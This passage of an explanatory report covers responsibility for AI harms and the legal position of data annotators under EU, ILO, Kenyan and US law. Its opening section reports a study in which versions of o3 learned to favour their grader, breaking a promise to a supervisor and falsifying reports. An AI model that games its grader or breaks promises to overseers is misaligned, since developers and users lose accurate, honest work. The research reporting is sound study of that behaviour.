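A later study supports Matthias's argument better than the flattering update does. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues investigated whether reinforcement learning teaches models to seek high scores from their grader, the automatic process that scores their answers in training. The researchers work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. In one example, a user asks for an odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicates that a grader rewards even ones, and the model gives an even number.

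Usually the difference is invisible. If the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that tries to please the grader gives the same answers as one that tries to do what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues therefore set the two against each other:

1. They took two copies of a partly trained version of OpenAI's model o3.
2. They trained one copy on invented documents, such as memos and news articles, according to which the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty.
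3. They trained the other copy on documents with these preferences reversed.
4. They gave both copies a programming task in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but can finish only by using it.

The measure is the difference between the two copies in how often they break the promise. The researchers compared an early and a late stage of the same training run:

| Stage of training | Grader said to reward finishing | Grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
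|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

More reinforcement learning made the model's honesty depend much more on what it had "read" about the grader. The pattern was similar on a task that gives the model an incentive to falsify a report. The researchers also tested harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. The grader's influence grew on average across these 14 tests, though the increase was small or uncertain on some. Conflicts between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed the results much less. These versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the percentages do not describe the product OpenAI sold.

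Matthias could cite this to support his third step. Nobody wrote an instruction to put the grader first, and developers who checked only whether the answers were right would not have noticed the habit. Højmark and colleagues also warn that it may be hard to train away, since a model caught breaking promises may learn only that this grader checks for honesty.

His opponents could cite the same results. The researchers expected to find the habit, because following the grader is a good way to score highly on almost any task. They traced it to the training, for which OpenAI chose the graders, the tasks and the amount. Their study also gives developers a way to measure the habit. A developer that trains a model in a similar way after July 2026 can hardly claim that nobody could have known, even if it still can't predict a particular broken promise. The gap therefore depends partly on the state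 of research, and developers can narrow it by looking for such habits before they release a model.

### Blaming annotators

If lack of control excuses a manufacturer, it excuses most annotators too. The contractors who preferred cautious answers about a cannonball and a pumpkin were following OpenAI's guidelines. A rater who had three minutes to check a medication dose for Google did not choose the time limit or the subject.

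People with little control over a system can still be blamed when it fails. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares them to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the passengers. The nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot switched off and left the pilots in a confusing situation.

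Pilots are skilled professionals who are present when things go wrong. Annotators have lower status, but they have usually finished their work months before the model harms anyone, and the public rarely knows who they are. A newspaper is therefore unlikely to blame one of them by name. People are more likely to blame annotators as a group, by attributing the harm to "annotator bias".

Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues (2023), who observed work at two annotation centres in India in the summer of 2022, write that people who regard a model as neutral will attribute its bias to the "subjectivities" of the workers who labelled its data. The researchers cite earlier studies which found that these workers have little chance to express any subjectivity, because clients design the tasks, write the instructions and decide what counts as good work. Clients also had most of the influence over the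 process and its results at the two centres.

A simple calculation supports their point. Suppose three annotators label each comment as offensive or not, and each makes a careless mistake on one comment in ten. The majority will be wrong when exactly two or all three are wrong:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If three annotators each mislabel 10% of items independently, a majority vote cuts the error rate to about 3%. Now suppose the guidelines tell annotators to mark a certain dialect word as offensive when its speakers use it as a greeting. All three will follow the instruction, and the vote will be unanimous and wrong. Hiring more annotators would not help. Errors that remain after a vote are more likely to come from the instructions, for which the client is usually responsible, or from a background that all the annotators share, for which the client is often responsible too.

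Annotators' individual choices matter when nobody else checks them. InstructGPT's contractors disagreed on about a quarter of their judgements, and most comparisons were labelled by only one person each. Annotator bias is real, but it's a poor explanation for what a model does until someone has read the guidelines the annotators were given. A useful test is whether another careful person with the same instructions and time would have given the same label. If so, the fault lies with whoever set the task. An annotator deserves blame for clicking at random to earn money faster, or for knowingly choosing a wrong label. Even then, a client that pays by the task and allows two minutes for each one has encouraged carelessness.

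### From "self-learning" robots to liable manufacturers

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a resolution asking the European Commission to propose legislation, distinguished training from self-learning. It argued, much as Matthias had, that robots would learn from their own experience in unforeseeable ways, and that the existing rules would then not be enough to identify who should pay.

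They suggested that liability should depend on how much instruction a robot had received and how autonomous it was. The longer the training, "the greater the responsibility of its trainer should be". But they warned against confusing skills from training with those "depending strictly on its self-learning abilities". For the long run, they asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. They insisted that a human had to be responsible for the time being.

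The distinction would be hard to apply to a real system. DeepSeek's R1-Zero had no worked solutions to imitate, so its reasoning might count as self-learned. Yet its developers supplied the questions, the reference answers and the reward, which sounds like training. AlphaGo Zero had no human answers to learn from, but if that meant its skill had no trainer, DeepMind would have been less responsible for the program it had designed most thoroughly. The resolution is the clearest case in which the idea of a self-taught machine might have affected who pays for harm, but it was not itself law, and the law that followed takes a different approach.

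The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer has to compensate people for certain kinds of harm from a defective product even if it was not at fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. One of the directive's recitals, the paragraphs that explain its purpose, covers learning machines and states that a company that builds a product that can "develop unexpected behaviour" should still have to pay when that behaviour does harm. The directive therefore treats unpredictability, which Matthias saw as a reason to excuse the manufacturer, as a feature that the manufacturer chose.

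A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. This defence does not work if the defect comes from updates or machine-learning algorithms that the manufacturer still controls. If continued learning changes a product substantially, it legally counts as newly supplied from that moment.

Matthias's examples would probably turn out like this:

| Example | Under the directive |
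|---|---|
| A robot pet learns to gallop to save its battery and injures a child | The manufacturer pays if the robot was less safe than people are entitled to expect |
| A program wrongly diagnoses cancer | The patient can claim for physical injury or a medically recognised psychological condition, if the program was defective |
| A lift makes an executive miss a meeting | No claim, because the loss is purely financial |
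| A vehicle falls into a hole on Mars | No claim, because the vehicle is professional equipment |

The directive therefore closes the gap for only some kinds of harm. Most people whom GPT-4o flattered in April 2025 would have had no claim even if the directive had already applied, because annoyance and bad advice are not enough. Someone who became ill as a result of the flattery might have had one.

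Injured people do not need to find out who labelled the data, because they can claim from the manufacturer. But they must prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, which could be difficult with a neural network. If proof is excessively difficult, a court should presume the defect or the link once the claimant has shown that it is likely. Courts can also order a company to disclose evidence, and should presume a defect if the company refuses. This evidence might include annotation guidelines or testers' reports, so a lawsuit could reveal instructions that a company would not otherwise publish.

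One defence brings back part of Matthias's argument, because it frees a manufacturer from liability if it can prove that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not what the company knew. For a model that favours its grader, the study by Højmark and colleagues would count against the manufacturer from the day it was published.

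Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. It applies to products that come onto the market after 8 December, a date that the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) made one day earlier. By August, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey of all 27 countries by the law firm Reed Smith. Twelve others had drafts, and Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands expected to pass theirs in the autumn. Seven had taken only first steps, and the firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. If a country misses the deadline, people injured there generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company, though national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

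The rules will also differ between countries. Germany plans to keep letting manufacturers defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect, except when the product is genetically engineered. Finland will continue to exclude this defence. If a chatbot made someone ill because of a fault that no researcher could have found, its manufacturer might escape liability in Germany but would have to pay in Finland.

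## Annotation work in law and policy

Product liability law helps people injured by a finished product. An annotator who falls ill from reading descriptions of abuse, or who waits for tasks without pay, has to rely on labour law, most of which applies only within one country. European law on AI mentions annotation only as a step in preparing data. The rules that could improve annotators' working conditions apply to platform workers in general, whom most people associate with food delivery and taxis.

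### Labels in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, sets strict rules for "high-risk" systems, such as programs that screen job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 10*, the official text as amended in July 2026, lists annotation and labelling, along with cleaning and aggregation, among the "data-preparation processing operations" that developers must manage properly. The article requires the data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors, but it has no rule about the people who do the labelling.

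Suppose two suppliers label X-rays for a diagnostic program, and each gets 2% of the labels wrong. One pays its annotators €2 an hour and the other €20. Under Article 10 their work is equally acceptable. The article might help annotators indirectly, because a developer whose annotators make mistakes because they are rushed may have to give them more time. But a company that can get accurate labels from badly treated people has no reason under Article 10 to treat them better.

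Developers also have to document how they made a system. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists what the makers of high-risk systems must record. For general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, the European Union's *Annex XI* covers information for the authorities, and the European Commission's *Annex XII* covers information for companies that build products on a model. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can choose to sign, provides a form for meeting these duties.

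| Document | What it covers on annotation | Who can see the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Annex IV | "Labelling procedures (e.g. for supervised learning)" | Authorities and official product assessors |
| Annex XI | How the developer obtained, selected and curated the data | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| Annex XII | Where the data came from and how the developer curated it | Companies that build on the model |
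| Code of practice | "Methods and resources used to annotate data" | The AI Office and national authorities, on request |

The form recommends about 300 words for the entry that has to cover annotation, how the company obtained its data, and how it generated any artificial data. The term "resources" might include the number of annotators, but the form has no question about their pay or location. The authorities must keep the answers confidential, although the code encourages companies to consider publishing some of them.

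The form's example of a good description of training, in which a model "is post-trained on a dataset of human preferences", also leaves out the people. This is unlikely to be due to ignorance, because the vice-chair of the group responsible for this part of the code, Rishi Bommasani, was one of the researchers behind the transparency index that scores companies on whether they disclose annotators' pay. The code was meant to spell out documentation that the AI Act already required, and the Act requires nothing on pay.

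The Act is mainly a product safety law, and such laws seldom set working conditions. Toy safety rules, for example, don't set wages in toy factories. But EU product laws can also cover labour conditions. The EU's 2023 regulation on batteries requires larger producers to look for risks such as child labour in their supplies of cobalt and some other minerals. Lawmakers could have written a similar duty for training data into the Act.

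The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed three other paragraphs of Article 10 but left the line on annotation as it was. It also postponed the duties for high-risk systems and let smaller companies supply simpler documentation. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, the duties now start in August 2028, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Provisional agreement reached on AI Omnibus package to amend EU AI Act*. Even the rules on label quality therefore do not yet apply to these systems.

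One provision of the AI Act leaves EU countries free to give workers stronger protection when employers use AI, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Such a law could benefit annotators if software assigns their tasks, but it would protect them as workers managed by AI rather than as people who help make it.

### Europe's rules for platform workers

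The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), is about workers' rights. One of its recitals describes "microwork" platforms, which split a job into small tasks that many people can do on their own computers, and gives "tagging" as an example. Tagging a picture means labelling it, so lawmakers evidently meant to include at least some annotators.

The European Union counts a company as a digital labour platform if its service meets four conditions:

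1. The company provides it at least partly online.
2. A customer requests it.
3. Organising paid work by individuals is an essential part of it, whether they work online or in a particular place.
4. It uses automated systems to monitor the workers or to make decisions about them.

Lena Simet and Anna Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch explain the EU law's main benefits for workers in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). If a platform controls someone's work, the law presumes that the person is an employee unless the company proves otherwise. Employees can claim the minimum wage and sick pay. Platforms must also tell workers how software judges their performance, and only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss them. The rules on software and personal data also cover people who are genuinely self-employed.

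Whether an annotator is protected depends on where and how she works. These invented cases would probably turn out as follows:

| Annotator | Does the directive apply? |
|---|---|
| A freelancer in Italy labels pictures for a platform whose software assigns the tasks and rates her | Yes |
| A man in Spain does the same work through a subcontractor | Yes, with the same level of protection |
| A doctor in France finds a rating job on a website that only lists vacancies | Not because of the website, which doesn't organise the work |
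| An employee of a labelling company in Bulgaria gets her tasks from a human supervisor | Probably not, but ordinary employment law applies |
| An employee of Sama labels text in Nairobi | No, because she works outside the EU |

The last case shows a gap between the two European laws. The AI Act applies to systems sold in Europe and the Platform Work Directive applies to work done in Europe, regardless of where the company is based. If someone in Nairobi labels training data for a high-risk system sold in Paris, the AI Act covers the labels, but the directive does not cover the person who made them.

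Even within Europe, the rules will be hard to enforce for online work. According to the directive's recitals, it is often unclear where such work takes place and who does it, and authorities cannot easily get figures on how many people do it. Inspectors can stop delivery riders in the street, but they have no comparable way to find people who rate chatbot answers at home.

All but four member states missed the 2 December 2026 deadline for putting the directive into national law (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline*). Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted laws by 1 December, according to Simet and Bacciarelli. Lithuania appears to be the fourth, judging by Haász (2026), *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* ("Only four countries complied by the deadline"). Eight governments, including those of Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. Unions fear that some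 countries will use the change to weaken protections they already have.

The EU's Court of Justice can fine countries for such delays, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million over a directive on whistle-blowers. Workers have some recourse in the meantime. Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for dismissing drivers through automated systems. An annotator in the Netherlands whose account was shut down by software might have a similar complaint, but she would first need to know that software had made the decision.

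### A global treaty on platform work

The International Labour Organization (ILO) is a United Nations agency in which governments, employers and unions negotiate labour standards. On 12 June 2026 it adopted its first treaty on platform work, Convention No. 193, by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) reports that the governments of the United States and New Zealand voted against it, and that Britain and Bangladesh were among the governments that abstained. The American and Bangladeshi positions matter for annotation because most of the best-known AI developers are American and many of the contractors who trained InstructGPT were Bangladeshi.

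The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) covers paid work that a platform organises or facilitates using automated systems, whether people do it online or in a particular place, and whatever their contractual status. It doesn't mention annotators by name, but Human Rights Watch counts data labelling and content moderation as such work. A country can exclude limited categories of platforms or workers if it faces serious problems, but it has to give reasons.

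Several articles address problems that annotators have reported. Governments must take steps to prevent work-related illness. Workers must be able to leave a situation that they reasonably believe presents "an imminent and serious danger" to their life or health. Platforms must tell people about automated monitoring before they start work, and workers can ask for a written explanation when software makes a significant decision against them.

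Valerio De Stefano, a law professor in Toronto, interprets the right to leave broadly in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* (De Stefano, 2026). He argues that online workers should not have to keep viewing harmful content without protection. He discloses that he assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, and an employer's lawyer would probably disagree with him. When the harm builds up over months, it may be hard to show that one more disturbing passage is an imminent danger. The general duty to prevent illness fits such cases better, but it leaves each government to decide what platforms must do.

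The treaty is weaker on pay. Only employees are entitled to the minimum wage, and governments only have to "give consideration" to extending it to the self-employed, so much depends on who counts as an employee. Governments must decide this mainly on the facts of the work and payment, and De Stefano concludes that a clause calling someone self-employed doesn't settle it. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *From invisibility to protection* cautions that the treaty's article on this leaves governments considerable room for interpretation. The treaty also has no rule on paying people while they wait for tasks, and unpaid waiting was one of the main complaints in the 2025 survey of American data workers.

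The treaty has a larger gap in how it covers the companies that buy the work. It creates duties for platforms and for intermediaries, which supply workers to platforms, but a developer that orders ratings from a platform is normally neither. Under the treaty, the developer is the "recipient or requestor" of a service, and governments don't have to make it share responsibility. They also don't have to give workers the right to know who the client is, and they must protect platforms' commercially sensitive information. Katya, the writer who never learned whose chatbot she was rating, might therefore still not have found out under the treaty.

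The treaty binds only countries that ratify it, and it takes effect a year after the first two ratify, in June 2027 at the earliest. The negotiators had also planned a non-binding recommendation with more detailed guidance but ran out of time. Each country that joins has to apply the rules to platforms operating and people working in its territory, so for an annotator in Nairobi it matters most whether Kenya ratifies. Governments will also need to find out how many such workers they have. The World Bank's estimate for all platform workers in 2023, quoted in WageIndicator's *A Historic Milestone for Platform Workers Worldwide*, ranged from 154 million to 435 million.

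### The Kenyan lawsuits

Kenyan courts have been considering whether a technology company is responsible for people its contractor employs, a question the treaty leaves open. The best-known cases come from content moderators, who decide which posts a social network should remove. Their work overlaps with annotation, since a decision that a post is hate speech can also serve as a label. Odongo, in *The human cost of keeping social media clean*, writes that workers at Sama both moderated posts and helped to train algorithms. Sama, which labelled abusive text for OpenAI, also provided most of Facebook's moderation for Africa, according to *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023).

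In 2022 Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta, over his working conditions. The following year more than 180 moderators sued Meta, Sama and another contractor, Majorel, over losing their jobs. Meta argued that it had not employed the moderators and that Kenyan courts had no authority over a foreign company. In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that the cases could continue in Kenya. The ruling was important for outsourced workers, but it did not decide whether Meta owed the moderators anything.

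More claims have followed. Thirty former moderators are demanding 3.6 billion shillings (roughly $28 million) from Meta and Sama, or 120 million shillings each, Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. One of them accuses the companies of abuse, intimidation and dismissing people who did not conform. Nabiswa reports in *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour* that more than 100 former workers want someone held accountable for conditions they describe as exploitative. Ngugi (2026) still treated accountability for the moderators' mental health as an open question in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* on 17 November 2026, more than four years after Motaung sued.

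Gathimba (2026) argues in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that Kenya's government wants outsourcing jobs and has in effect taken Meta's side. She is writing about a lawsuit in which two Ethiopians and a Kenyan institute allege that Facebook's algorithms spread hatred during the war in Tigray, but the government has the same interest in labour cases. In 2024 a bill in Kenya's Senate proposed making outsourcing companies, rather than their foreign clients, answerable for workers' claims.

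The jobs can disappear quickly. In April 2026 Sama announced it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi because Meta had ended a contract, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Sama said it had tried to persuade its client to stay. It is hard to see a client with that much influence over a thousand jobs as a bystander, but this is an argument about fairness, and a court will want evidence of who controlled the work.

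### How annotators organise

Besides going to court, Kenyan workers have organised and petitioned parliament. In May 2023, more than 150 people who had worked on Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT voted in Nairobi to form a union of African content moderators. That July, some workers who had labelled text for OpenAI asked Kenya's parliament to investigate their treatment. The Data Labelers Association formed later. In the United States, raters for Google had already won a raise with help from the Alphabet Workers Union.

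Office workers in Nairobi knew their colleagues, but annotators who work from home often know neither one another nor the client, and a platform can replace them with people in another country. The EU's Platform Work Directive addresses part of this problem by requiring platforms to provide a private channel through which workers can communicate and organise. This rule may help annotators more than delivery riders, who inspired most of the debate but can already meet outside restaurants. It will not help a European annotator bargain alongside a Kenyan one who does the same tasks.

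### A letter and lawsuits in the United States

In September 2023 Senator Edward Markey, Representative Pramila Jayapal and other Democrats wrote to nine companies, including OpenAI, Google and Scale AI. They asked how the companies paid, supervised and protected the people who label data and check chatbots' answers. The companies were not legally required to answer, and no federal law on annotation work followed.

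From December 2024, several workers sued Scale AI in California, accusing it of treating employees as independent contractors and underpaying them. A similar suit began in May 2025 against Surge AI, another labelling company. A separate case against Scale AI, from January 2025, alleged psychological harm from disturbing material. The US Department of Labor had also been investigating whether Scale AI complied with wage law, but dropped the inquiry in May 2025.

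California is a favourable place for such claims. To treat someone as a contractor there, a company generally has to prove all of the following:

1. The worker is free from its control in doing the work.
2. The work is outside the company's usual business.
3. The worker has an independent trade or business of the same kind.

A bakery that hires a plumber can easily meet the second condition, but a labelling company that hires labellers will find it much harder unless it can persuade a court that its real business is something else, such as running a marketplace. Whether these workers are employees therefore depends partly on how the company describes itself, so being seen as a technology company has legal as well as financial advantages. But the rule is Californian, and many other states use tests that companies can satisfy more easily.

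### China's labelling industry

China's government, by contrast, has made data labelling the focus of a policy. In January 2025, the National Data Administration and other central bodies published guidelines for developing the industry, with a target of more than 20% average annual growth up to 2027. The government had already chosen seven cities, including Chengdu and Hefei, as bases for labelling, and had recognised "AI trainer" as an official occupation in 2020.

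These plans acknowledge that Chinese AI depends on human labelling. They describe the work as necessary for better AI and as a source of jobs, skills and growth, especially outside the richest cities. However, they focus on developing the industry, and official support for an industry does not guarantee good pay. China is therefore a useful counterexample to the idea that workers will be protected once policymakers notice them. It is weaker evidence about the effect of language, because Chinese labour politics differ from European or American labour politics in many other ways, including the lack of independent unions.

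### Did talk of self-taught machines distract lawmakers?

If policymakers kept hearing that machines taught themselves, they may not have thought to ask about the people who helped train them. Some evidence is consistent with this. In *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2020), Thilo Hagendorff compared 22 sets of AI guidelines and found that they rarely covered the technology's hidden social and environmental burdens, including labelling. The European Union's legal definition includes models trained with "self-supervision at scale" but has no matching phrase for the human ratings that usually follow.

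Hagendorff's comparison shows that the subject was missing, but not why. A better test would use transcripts of parliamentary hearings from before and after January 2023, when Perrigo reported on the Kenyan workers. Researchers could count how often speakers mentioned labellers, and check whether speakers who described AI as self-taught mentioned them less often than others at the same hearing. Even then, speakers uninterested in labour might be more likely to describe AI that way.

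The AI Act is fairly strong evidence, at least for Europe, against the claim that describing machines as self-taught hides the people who supervise them. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 already used the words "annotation" and "labelling". Its drafters knew that training data needed labels, and they regulated labelling to benefit the people who would use the product.

Delivery riders are among the most visible workers in any European city, but visibility has not secured them a minimum wage. 23 of the 27 EU governments failed to put the Platform Work Directive into law on time, and Simet and Bacciarelli cite a survey of about 1,000 workers in Paris and Bordeaux who earned less than €4 an hour after expenses. Better descriptions of machine learning would therefore probably not have secured a minimum wage for annotators.

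Other factors explain the gaps more directly. A European law on platform work does nothing for workers in Nairobi because they are outside Europe. Subcontracting allowed Meta to argue that the moderators were not its employees, and it is also why the ILO treaty places no duties on the companies that order labels. Annotators had less influence than the companies partly because their unions were weak, though annotators did gain from the general campaign for gig workers. A 2024 EU directive on corporate due diligence could protect some annotators abroad, because it requires very large companies to look for human rights abuses among their suppliers, but the EU has since narrowed and delayed it. Lobbying over costs is a more likely reason for those changes than a belief that machines teach themselves.

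Language may still have affected how soon politicians paid attention. The letter from Markey and Jayapal came eight months after Perrigo's report, so new information evidently could prompt them to act. But that information came from internal documents, and better wording would not have revealed it.

The same reporting had much less effect on binding rules. The European Commission had proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, more than a year before the reporting appeared. The ILO put platform work on its agenda in 2023, but De Stefano had written the ILO's first paper on the subject in 2016. Both efforts would probably have gone ahead without the news from Kenya, and neither was designed mainly for annotators. The EU adopted the AI Act 17 months after Perrigo's report and amended it two years later, but it didn't add a rule on annotators' pay or health either time.
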